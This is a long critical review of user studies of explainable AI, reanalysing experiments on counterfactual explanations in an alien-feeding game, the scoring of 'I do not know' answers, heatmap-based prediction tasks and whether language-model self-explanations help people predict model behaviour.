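The counterfactuals may have caused some of these mistakes. Kuhl and colleagues explain that an overly complex decision tree can fit accidental patterns and produce counterfactuals that change irrelevant plants. They limited the tree's size to reduce this, but acknowledge that the irrelevant plants may still have varied between counterfactuals. A player who sees a better meal with an extra leaf of plant 3 could reasonably conclude that plant 3 helps.

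A fairer score would be the share of relevant plants a player ticks minus the share of irrelevant plants they tick. Players who ticked at random would then average zero, however many boxes they ticked. Based on the published figures, the counterfactual group would score between 0.23 and 0.39 and the control group between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how many people in each group ticked plant 4. The ranges overlap slightly, but they suggest that the counterfactual group knew more.

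The result for plant 2 alone is stronger. If the groups were equally likely to tick it, a split as lopsided as 22 of 22 against 12 of 21 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Kuhl and colleagues singled out this plant after seeing the results, which makes a striking difference easier to find. But the difference remains statistically significant after a correction for all ten combinations of plant and question, so the people who played better did know more about the most important plant.

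### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes a version of the game from November 2021 that gave every player counterfactuals and compared two types, closest and plausible. A closest counterfactual makes the smallest change to the player's meal that gives a better result. That change can produce a case unlike anything in the model's training data, so some researchers restrict counterfactuals to realistic cases. In this experiment, plausible counterfactuals had to be meals from the training data, and they typically differed more from the player's meal than the closest ones did.

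The rule again involved plants 2, 4 and 5, but was easier to satisfy. Plant 2 worked if the meal contained one or two leaves of plant 4 *or* at least four leaves of plant 5. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people, 50 for each type of counterfactual, and removed 26 for careless or suspicious responses. They analyzed data from the remaining 74, of whom 40 had seen closest counterfactuals and 34 had seen plausible ones.

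The group shown the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than the group shown plausible ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The difference was significant only after the last two meals, and the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.03). This version of the game also multiplied the pack by a factor of up to two after each meal, so a player who found a good diet early could keep doubling her pack. Kuhl and colleagues later switched to adding and subtracting aliens because a few very large packs could disproportionately influence the results. The advantage of closest over plausible counterfactuals is therefore less certain than the advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation.

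The closest group's better play did not come with better answers. The table compares both groups with two kinds of player who know nothing.

| | Closest | Plausible | Flipping coins | Ticking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on relevant plants | 2.85 | 3.21 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Matches on irrelevant plants | 3.13 | 3.18 | 2.5 | 3 |

Kuhl and colleagues tested each group's scores against 2.5. The plausible group scored significantly higher on both questions. The closest group did so for irrelevant plants but not for relevant ones (p = 0.33). These tests don't compare the two groups directly, so they don't establish that plausible counterfactuals taught people which plants mattered while closest counterfactuals only helped them play.

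But these tests compare each group with a fixed number, not with the other group. If two classes average 49 and 52 on an exam with a pass mark of 50, they fall on opposite sides of the line without differing much. Kuhl and colleagues also compared the groups directly and found no significant difference on relevant plants (p = 0.26). The plausible group was ahead by 0.36 of a match, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true difference could be zero or slightly favor the closest group. The researchers conclude only that the groups answered comparably.

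The conclusion about what the closest group knew also depends on using 2.5 as the chance level. Compared with a player who ticks nothing, the group did clearly better on relevant plants (2.85 against 2) but not on irrelevant ones (3.13 against 3), which reverses the conclusion. Neither baseline is obviously right, because nobody knows how often these players would tick a box when they didn't know the answer.

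### Why better players might not give better answers

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players may form a rough mental model that is good enough for choosing meals but too vague for them to say which plants matter. This is close to Broadbent's idea of skill without explicit knowledge. The two-plant experiment looks like a good example, because the groups differed greatly in how well they played but hardly at all in their answers.

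A simpler explanation, however, is that players copy the counterfactuals. A player can see a better meal on the screen, remember its five numbers and enter them on the next turn. Her pack then grows although she has learned nothing, consciously or otherwise, about which plants matter. Mara did much the same when she reapplied for $9,000. Players at the sugar factory had no such advice to copy, so they must have improved by learning something.

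The game does not separate copying from learning, because the counterfactual group receives advice right up to the last two meals. Kuhl and colleagues argue that the difference in play makes it unlikely that both groups had equally good mental models. Their argument assumes that explanations improve performance by improving understanding, but players could also do better by copying the advice. In that case, their success would be weak evidence of good mental models. The game data are public, so anyone could check how often a player's next meal matched the counterfactual she had just seen.

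A test that is too coarse would also produce this pattern, and the evidence for this explanation is more direct. The groups in the two-plant experiment differed sharply on plant 2, but the difference did not show in the total score. The questions also cover only which plants matter, while feeding the aliens well depends on the number of leaves too. A player who knows that plants 2 and 4 matter, but thinks that more of plant 4 is better, would get a perfect score and still shrink her pack. The test therefore fails Shanks and St. John's information criterion for assessing whether players are aware of what they have learned.

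The wording is also a problem. Someone who has always served one leaf of plant 4 might reasonably say that plant 2 increased the pack and plant 4 did not. Because plant 4 is relevant under the rule, she would lose a point for accurately describing what she saw.

The two measures also cover different periods. Pack size reflects the results of all 12 meals, while the questions test what the player knows at the end. Suppose one player fails with her first two meals and then serves the best diet ten times. Her pack falls from 20 to 2 and can then grow to 102. Another player fails eight times, finds the same diet and finishes with at most 42. Both could now give the same answers to the questions. *For Better or Worse* acknowledges that the design may favor players who find a good strategy early. Some of the control players in the two-plant experiment may have reached the same knowledge later.

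Good players may also have seen less of the system because they repeated what worked, as Buchner and colleagues argued for the sugar factory. In the alien game, they stop receiving counterfactuals once their meals are close to optimal. A player can discover that plant 3 does nothing only by changing its amount, which seems risky when the pack is growing.

In the three-plant experiment, the control group had the opposite problem. A pack can fall to two aliens after two bad meals, and from then on a meal that would have shrunk a larger pack by one alien looks the same as one that would have shrunk it by ten. These players could try any number of combinations without seeing which were nearly right. Counterfactuals gave the other group information that its failures could not provide, which would help explain why both play and answers improved.

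The closest group played better than the plausible group but scored slightly lower on relevant plants. The difference in scores is too uncertain to need an explanation, but unequal experience might also account for it. A plausible counterfactual changes more of the meal, so it may be harder to use but show more of the system. A better check would be whether players who repeated their meals gave worse answers than others in the same group, but the published comparisons of group averages cannot show this.

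The two-plant experiment supports the coarse-test explanation more than the others, because the groups' answers about plant 2 differed in a way the total score did not show. Copying probably contributed to the advantage in play, but it is unclear how much. Neither explanation requires that the players had a skill they could not put into words.

### Counterfactuals for house prices

Other studies have found no improvement in performance. Kuhl and colleagues describe a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which a hypothetical system supported decisions about diabetes. Counterfactual-style explanations helped people identify the inputs that mattered but did not improve their performance, the reverse of the result with the two-plant rule. Kuhl and colleagues think that people benefit more from counterfactuals when they can act on them and see the results than when they study a series of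 prepared examples.

A larger experiment gave people plenty of feedback but still found no reliable benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw either no explanation, feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual might state that the model would predict a price €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square meters. An interval counterfactual could give a range of 90 to 105 square meters instead of a single value.

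The researchers measured understanding in two ways. For the first 20 houses, participants saw ten features of each house, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. A smaller error counted as better understanding. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. Estimating the AI's prediction is called forward simulation. Nobody had to say which features the model used or how it used them, so the study had no knowledge test like the one in the alien game.

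When people could see the AI's prediction, those who received interval counterfactuals made errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those who received no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the second set of houses, none of the explanations significantly improved either estimate.

In Röber and colleagues' study, intervals beat no explanation and ordinary counterfactuals narrowly failed to, but the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The paper's claim that the results "firmly establish the superiority" of intervals is therefore too strong. Separate comparisons with no explanation cannot rank the two types, just as separate tests against chance cannot rank the closest and plausible groups. The result for ordinary counterfactuals is best read as a failure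 to confirm a benefit, not as evidence that there is none.

It also does not contradict the alien game, because success in the two tasks depends on different things. In the alien game, the decision tree decides what happens to the pack, so the true answer and the model's output (*f* and *g* in Chen and colleagues' terms) are the same. Anything a player learns about the model helps her play, and each counterfactual shows her a better move. The price of a house does not depend on the AI's prediction, so knowing what would make the model predict €50,000 less does little to help a participant judge whether its current prediction is right.

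The advantage of intervals may not reflect understanding either. In a final set of 30 houses, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. When all the features were visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. Across all groups, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Intervals may have made people more willing to stay close to the AI's prediction, which would have reduced their errors in the first set of houses even if they had learned nothing about how the model worked. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared once the prediction was hidden.

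## Upward and downward counterfactuals: what happens to people who answer "I do not know"

In the alien-feeding game, each counterfactual showed players a meal that would have given a better result. Psychologists call this an upward counterfactual, while a downward counterfactual describes a worse result. Upward counterfactuals tend to change what people do next, but the effect of downward ones is less predictable because they can make people complacent or alert them to a danger. *For Better or Worse* describes an April 2023 experiment in which Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer compared the two. Players who received no explanation had the highest average on the knowledge test, probably because the researchers removed everyone who answered "I do not know".

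### Better, worse, both or neither

The researchers recruited 161 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies, and divided them into four groups of 40 or 41. Everyone played the two-plant version of the game. For each pair of meals, the upward group saw two slightly better alternatives, the downward group saw two slightly worse ones, and the mixed group saw one of each. The control group again saw no alternatives. Three players failed the attention checks, which left 158 in the analysis of play.

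| | No explanation | Upward | Mixed | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the analysis of play | 40 | 39 | 41 | 38 |
| Average knowledge score, out of 10 | 6.700 | 6.615 | 6.000 | 5.241 |
| Standard error of that average | 0.548 | 0.261 | 0.342 | 0.390 |
| Average rating of the feedback, out of 1 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.705 |

The upward group played best. Its packs were significantly larger than the control group's from the fourth meal on, the downward group's from the seventh, and the mixed group's from the eighth. The mixed group beat the control group over the last five meals and the downward group over the last two. The downward and control groups did not differ significantly at any point.

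The researchers suggest that upward counterfactuals suit players who are trying to improve, and that downward ones may have made players complacent. Another possible reason is that a meal with four leaves of plant 4 is already close to the worst possible, so a slightly worse one probably reflects little more than accidental patterns in the decision tree. Once a player has found a good meal, a downward counterfactual can teach her something, for example that a third leaf of plant 4 would ruin it, but by then she needs the help less.

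The groups' ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl said it was surprising that even the control group gave similar ratings. But the control group had no counterfactuals to rate, and in the 2022 questionnaire its members rated the overview of their past choices instead. If the control group did the same in the 2023 questionnaire, the similar ratings show only that people were about as satisfied with a plain overview as others were with counterfactuals.

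### Why the control group scored so well

The knowledge test used the same two checkbox questions as before, and the researchers added up the matches on both. This total has a clearer chance level than either question alone. If a player who knows nothing ticks fewer boxes, her expected score rises on the question about relevant plants and falls by the same amount on the other. Her expected total is therefore 5 matches, as long as she is equally likely to tick a box on both questions.

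By this standard, the downward group showed almost no knowledge, since its average was less than one standard error above 5. The control group scored 1.7 matches above chance, although it had played no better. Its lead over the upward group was less than a tenth of a match, which is too small to be meaningful by itself. Only the upward and downward groups differed significantly (p = 0.028). The result that needs explaining is that people without explanations appeared to know as much as those with the best ones.

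The researchers attribute this result to removing "I do not know" answers before the analysis, because a relatively high proportion of the control group had given them. The players who remained may have been the group's most knowledgeable and confident members.

Suppose 40 people play without explanations. Twenty of them work out something about the plants and average 6.7 on the test. The other twenty learn nothing and answer "I do not know". The group's average is 6.7 if the researcher excludes the second twenty and 5.85 if she gives them the chance score of 5, even though the group knows the same amount in both cases.

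The published figures suggest that the real numbers were close to these. The paper does not report how many people the researchers dropped, but the control group's average score was 6.700, which whole-number scores can produce only if the number of players is a multiple of ten. The standard error fits only 20 or 40 players, and 40 would mean that nobody was missing. The score therefore almost certainly comes from 20 of the group's 40 members. Across all four groups, 12 people had no usable survey data for other reasons, such as technical faults. Even if all 12 were in the control group, at least eight of its 20 missing members must have answered "I do not know".

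Kuhl and colleagues seem to have scored everyone in the 2022 experiment with the same rule, so it can serve as a rough check. The averages on the two questions add up to 5.86 for the control group and 6.00 for the counterfactual group. The control group's total is far closer to the invented 5.85 than to 6.7, but the check is only rough because those players came from Mechanical Turk.

This problem affects the difference between the upward and downward groups less. By the same reasoning, the downward average comes from 29 of 38 players and the upward average from either 26 or all 39. If every missing player in both groups had scored 5, the upward group would still lead by at least 0.9 matches.

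### What to do with the missing answers

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but it doesn't ensure that the people who later answer a question are similar across groups. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, illustrate this with an experiment on political hostility. Researchers asked 986 people to have an online conversation with a supporter of the other party, but told only some of them who their partner was. Only 469 finished both the conversation and the survey, and those who had been told were more likely to finish. The people who finished may therefore have differed between the two groups in their interest in politics.

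To compare the remedies, suppose the invented study also has 40 players who receive explanations, and 30 of them answer, again averaging 6.7.

| Treatment of "I do not know" | With explanations | Without explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the person | 6.70 | 6.70 | 0 |
| Count every answer as wrong (0) | 5.03 | 3.35 | 1.68 |
| Score at chance (5) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 0.43 |
| Report the rate | 25% | 50% | −25 points |
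| Worst-case bounds | 5.03 to 7.53 | 3.35 to 8.35 | −3.33 to 4.18 |
| Trimming bounds | 6.05 to 7.55 | 6.70 | −0.65 to 0.85 |

Surveys often count "don't know" as wrong. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) does this with 13 true-or-false science questions, and also uses "don't know" answers as a sign of low confidence. People who guess instead of admitting ignorance will then tend to score higher on both knowledge and confidence, so the scoring itself creates some of the relationship between the two. Giving people a zero for answering "don't know" would be even harsher on the plant test. Nobody gets zero matches out of ten through ignorance, because that requires classifying every plant backwards on both questions. Counting these answers as wrong would be fair only if everyone who didn't know said so, but some people guess and get about five points.

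Political scientists have long argued over whether people who answer "don't know" have knowledge they don't report. Mondak, in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, objected to grouping these answers with incorrect ones. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, found that they reflect less knowledge than incorrect answers do, across personality types. This finding fits a chance score at least as well as a score of zero, because someone who knows nothing about the plants would still average 5 by guessing.

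Scoring "I do not know" at chance assumes that people who choose it know nothing, which is often nearly true. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that only about 3 percent of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" on a question with fixed options. But Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, found that Mechanical Turk workers hid knowledge by marking "don't know", while people on two other survey platforms did not. They think attention checks and other quality controls teach the workers to avoid errors. Brown and Pope did not test Prolific, but the 2023 alien players also had to pass attention checks, so a score of 5 may understate what some of them knew.

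The right treatment may vary even within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyzes a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. On some questions, mostly in mathematics, people's likelihood of answering varied significantly with their ability, so the paper describes penalizing a blank as reasonable. In the other sections, ability made little difference to whether people answered.

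Reporting the rate of "I do not know" answers requires no assumption about what these people know. *Beyond Missing Data* (2025) counted such answers across 396 questions in UK Biobank, a large health study, to see whether they were an early sign of vulnerability to dementia, and kept them separate from data missing for other reasons. The rate can also reveal differences between groups that average scores do not. In the 2023 game, 29 of the 38 downward players have a knowledge score, compared with 20 of the 40 control players, yet the downward players scored close to chance. Their counterfactuals may have made them more willing to answer without teaching them the right answers.

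Upper and lower bounds show how far the missing answers could change a result. To calculate worst-case bounds, the researcher gives every missing person in one group the lowest possible score and every missing person in the other the highest, then does the reverse. This assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 10, but the bounds are usually too wide to be useful. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) calculated worst-case bounds for a US job-training program, where people without jobs had no wages to compare. The bounds on the program's effect on wages ran from −75 to 80 percent.

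Lee's alternative, trimming, relies on a stronger assumption, which in the invented study is that anyone who would answer without an explanation would also answer with one. The 20 people who answered without explanations then have about 20 counterparts among the 30 who answered with explanations. The other ten answered only because they had explanations. The researcher can't tell which ten these are, so she removes the ten highest scores to get a lower bound and the ten lowest to get an upper bound. If ten of the 30 scored 5, nine scored 7 and eleven scored 8, the remaining 20 average 6.05 without the highest scores and 7.55 without the lowest. Comparing these averages with 6.7 gives the bounds in the table, which apply only to people who would answer either way.

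Trimming works best when the groups decline to answer at similar rates, even if many people decline. Ninety weeks into the job-training study, wages were missing for about 54 percent of people, but Lee still estimated the effect at between 4.2 and 4.3 percent. The rates in the 2023 game probably differed too much to give such a narrow range. The assumption behind trimming might also fail, because a confusing counterfactual could make someone doubt an answer she would otherwise have given. Samii and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the assumption failed for some people in the conversation experiment. Their method relaxes the assumption by using background information about participants, but the alien study collected only age and gender, which would probably not help much.

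For the plant test, the most sensible single figure is the chance score of 5, because someone who knows nothing would get that on average by guessing. Researchers should report it beside the rate of "I do not know" answers, so that readers can see how much of the average the researchers filled in.

### UFCE and DiCE

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the game to compare two algorithms for computing counterfactuals. Players fed a single alien on each of three planets, with a limited budget for leaves. Plants 2, 4 and 5 mattered. Players in two of the three groups could press a Help button for a counterfactual after a failed attempt, and could set the range of leaves it could suggest. One group's suggestions came from User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), which looks for the smallest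 change within the player's limits. The other group's came from Diverse Counterfactual Explanation (DiCE), which looks for alternatives close to the player's choice but different from one another.

The researchers again scored understanding by counting matches with the true relevant and irrelevant plants. Both groups with counterfactuals scored higher than the control group (p = 0.014 for UFCE and 0.026 for DiCE), but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). In the game, the UFCE group beat the DiCE group (p = 0.022), and both beat the control group. Similarly, in the earlier result, closest counterfactuals led to better play than plausible ones but not to better answers. DiCE players more often changed plants 1 and 3, which used up their budget for no benefit. UFCE players also reported relying more on the suggestions, so they may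 have done better partly by following them. With 20 people in the UFCE group and 26 in the DiCE group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in knowledge.

Suffian and colleagues handled missing data by excluding whole participants. Of 101 people, 86 finished the game and the questionnaire. The researchers removed 13 of these for failing an attention question and three for faulty data, leaving 70. The paper gives no rule for "I do not know" answers about the plants. Excluding whole participants can make groups less comparable. The DiCE group lost 10 of its 36 members to the attention and data checks, while the control group lost 3 of 27 and the UFCE group 3 of 23. If inattentive players learn less, these exclusions raised the DiCE group's knowledge score more than the others'.

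Unanswered questions also affected the ratings. UFCE players reported feeling safer relying on the suggestions than DiCE players did (p = 0.009), which the paper cites as evidence of greater trust. But the published averages and test results imply that only 14 of the 20 UFCE players answered that question. If the other six skipped it because they were unsure whether the suggestions were safe, the reported difference is too large.

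## Predicting the AI correctly while naming the wrong rule

The alien game's questions listed the five plants, so players never had to describe the rule themselves. Baer and colleagues had people predict an AI's decisions and then say in their own words what pattern the AI used. Among the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly. Eleven of those 23 described the wrong pattern or none.

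### Forward simulation as a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed evaluating explanations by forward simulation. In their version, people see an explanation of a case and predict the model's output for that same case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations make this prediction trivial. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so a person can read off the answer.

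Hase and Bansal had people study explanations of some cases and predict the model's answers on others. They measured accuracy before and after each person saw the explanations, and required an answer to every question. They balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that people could not do well just by knowing the true answer.

With these controls, few explanations helped. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on 32 students, using movie reviews and income records. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students had to predict the effect of editing an input. The other 18 comparisons were not statistically significant. About one in 20 comparisons would be significant by chance, so even the two gains are weak evidence. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and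 colleagues, 2021) tested feature attributions on 1,150 people and found that the attributions' usefulness varied widely across three real-world scenarios.

People can still use what they already know when the cases are balanced. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants were already good at predicting a model's output before they saw any explanation, probably because they could read the reviews and classify them unaided. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task that nobody knows anything about.

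### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Each case in their experiment is a curve of 200 points. Most of it is a random walk, in which each point moves up or down from the last by a small random amount. Somewhere along it, the researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points wide. Curves with an added peak belong to Class A, and those with an added valley belong to Class B. The random walk also produces bumps and dips of about the same size, so someone looking at the curve alone can't easily tell which one was added.

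A heatmap marks the part of the curve that determined the class. It looks like a feature attribution, but the researchers drew it themselves, and no real AI produced the classifications. Peaks and valleys get the same coloring and can occur anywhere on the curve, so to predict the class, a person has to check whether the highlighted part contains a peak or a valley.

The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. The region was off by four or five points at 85 percent correctness and by 13 or 14 at 55 percent. Even at 55 percent, the middle of the peak or valley stayed just inside the highlighted region.

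The 200 participants came from Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw heatmaps at only one of four levels of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 training curves and saw the AI's classification after each one, then predicted 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5. The table also includes the participants' descriptions of the rule.

| Correctness of the heatmap | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
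|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| Mean accuracy on the test curves | .690 | .625 | .544 | .525 |
| Standard deviation | .237 | .179 | .131 | .125 |
| Described the right rule | 14 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Described a wrong rule | 31 | 25 | 37 | 33 |
| Described no rule | 6 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

In each of five planned comparisons, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of .10 (two extra errors in 20 predictions) or more. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 percent correctness (by .146) and at 55 percent (by .165) than at 100 percent. The drop of .081 between 85 and 70 percent was also significant. Between 100 and 85 percent the result was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of .066 and a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Between 70 and 55 percent they found no significant drop and could rule out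 one as large as .10.

They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference. A simpler reading is that accuracy could hardly fall any further. If everyone had flipped a coin for all 20 curves, the standard deviation would have been about .11, not far below the values at 70 and 55 percent.

The 70 percent heatmap was nearly useless, which is a little surprising because it still covered most of the peak or valley. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it fairly well. The errors may have interfered during training, when people were still working out what to look for. But each participant saw the same level of correctness in training and in the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the errors made the rule harder to learn or harder to apply.

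The average score for fully correct heatmaps also describes few of the people who saw them, because their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. If the 23 people who scored at least .8 averaged .9, the other 28 averaged .52. Someone guessing has about a 0.6 percent chance of scoring at least .8 (16 or more right), so we would expect fewer than one such score among 51 people from guessing alone. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, nobody scored above .75. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

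### Scoring the descriptions

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used to distinguish the classes. Two coders independently sorted all 200 answers. An answer was correct if it mentioned localized peaks or troughs, and incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend, the variance or the position of the highlighted region. The coders marked an answer as "none" if the participant reported no pattern or described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas."

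The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers (86.5 percent) and settled the other 27 by discussion. Because most answers were incorrect, two coders who assigned the categories at random in similar proportions would have agreed about 47 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was .745, meaning that the coders achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

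The next table compares prediction and description for the people who saw fully correct heatmaps.

| Accuracy on the test curves | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| .8 or higher (23 people) | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Below .8 (28 people) | 2 | 22 | 4 |

The two measures are clearly related. Of the 14 people who described the right rule, 12 predicted well, compared with 11 of the other 37. But nearly half of the good predictors did not describe the right rule, so accurate prediction does not prove that someone can state it.

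At 85 percent correctness, the opposite mismatch was more common. Seventeen people described the right rule, but only eight of them scored at least .8, compared with 12 of 14 at full correctness. The difference is suggestive, but chance would produce one that large about 6 percent of the time. A slightly misplaced heatmap can make individual curves harder to read, and someone who knows the rule but misreads five curves falls below the cutoff.

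Lenient scoring could explain some of these nine people too. A brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct, even if the writer had noticed only that the curves were bumpy. At the two lowest levels, where nobody predicted well, 6 of 98 people still received credit for the right rule. At the same rate, about three of the 51 people at 85 percent would have received undeserved credit.

### Why good predictors might describe the wrong rule

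Some people may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule. A peak tends to lift the highlighted stretch above the rest of the curve, so a person could answer "Class A" whenever that stretch is high. This method is wrong because a valley in a high part of the curve still belongs to Class B. But a rough calculation using Baer and colleagues' settings suggests that such a person would be right 70 to 85 percent of the time, depending on whether they judged the whole highlighted stretch or only its middle. The sugar-factory players who relied on 900 workers had a similar mistaken belief.

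Others may have learned the shape but struggled to describe it, since few people have practice describing abstract curves. This explanation fits the two good predictors who reported no pattern better than the nine who named a wrong one, though someone who writes "upward trend" might mean the rise toward a peak.

Coding errors probably explain less of the mismatch. The coders' first decisions disagreed 13.5 percent of the time. If their final decisions were wrong that often, about three of the 23 good predictors would be coded incorrectly, far fewer than the 11 whose descriptions did not match their predictions. This estimate could be too low, because two coders who follow the same guidelines can misread a vague answer in the same way.

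The question itself may also have contributed. Participants had to say what the AI used, not how they had decided, so someone could have looked for bumps and dips while supposing that the AI did something more sophisticated. Participants were also asked how their approach had changed during training, but most wrote that they had used trial and error, had not changed their approach or had not found a pattern.

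Baer and colleagues propose having participants think aloud while they predict, or interviewing them afterward. An interviewer could ask what someone meant by "trend", which would show whether the coders had misread the answer. The interviewer could also ask for a drawing of a typical Class A curve. Someone who knew the shape but lacked the words would draw a local peak, while someone who relied on height might just draw a high stretch.

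The researcher could test the same thing without any conversation by showing a valley in a high part of the curve and a peak in a low part. A person who had learned the shape would get both right, whatever rule she wrote down, while a person who relied on height would get both wrong. These follow-ups would have to come soon after the test, since people may forget how they made their choices or invent a tidier account of them.

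### Ratings that track accuracy only sometimes

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including that they understood how the AI works. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed with that statement. Agreement was 40 percent when the heatmaps were 70 percent correct and 37 percent when they were 55 percent correct, although almost everyone at those two levels was predicting at close to chance.

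When the heatmaps were fully correct, the correlations between the five ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. At lower levels of correctness they were mostly near zero, except for helpfulness ratings, which correlated with accuracy at .25 when the heatmaps were 85 percent correct and .22 when they were 55 percent correct. Baer and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found ratings uninformative partly because of the explanations those studies used.

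At the two lowest levels, however, differences in accuracy were mostly luck, so the ratings could not be expected to correlate with them. The Kuder-Richardson 21 formula, which estimates a test's reliability from its mean and spread, gives about .85 for the prediction test with fully correct heatmaps and .67 at 85 percent correctness, but less than .3 at 70 and 55 percent. The near-zero correlations at 85 percent are harder to explain this way, because many people at that level did differ in how well they could predict the AI.

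The researchers also split the people with fully correct heatmaps into two groups at a prediction accuracy of .8. The correlations were .21 to .33 among the good predictors and −.15 to .10 among the rest. With only 23 and 28 people in the groups, these estimates are too imprecise to show that ratings work only for good predictors.

### Language models that explain their own answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a prediction test for explanations from large language models. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then infers how the model will answer related questions. An explanation is precise if these inferences match what the model does. The paper found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were not more precise. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation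 Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer variations on yes-or-no questions. After the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from .614 to .634. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance or the benefit of a second look.

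The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. They tended to predict well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. These reasons resemble the descriptions that Baer and colleagues collected, but Hong and Roth could not score them as right or wrong because nobody knows what rule GPT-4 follows.

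In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the step-by-step reasoning that two models had written for school math problems, removed one sentence at a time and recorded which later sentences changed. This gave them a partial ground truth for which sentences affected which. Eighty people then had to choose which of four sentences had affected a later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, against a chance level of 25 percent.

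The readers may have understood the reasoning despite this low score. In one question, the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing this sentence changes how the model continues, but a reader looking for the step that the solution depends on would sensibly ignore it.

Most of the newest studies replace the human predictor with another language model, which is cheaper. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

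(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the models' own explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer, the score for the Claude 4.5 models fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 percent. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, so self-knowledge may contribute something.

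Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same for reasoning written before the answer. It raised a predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written afterward. Reading the Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of Llama itself by 24 points, and still improved predictions of other models by 18 points on average.

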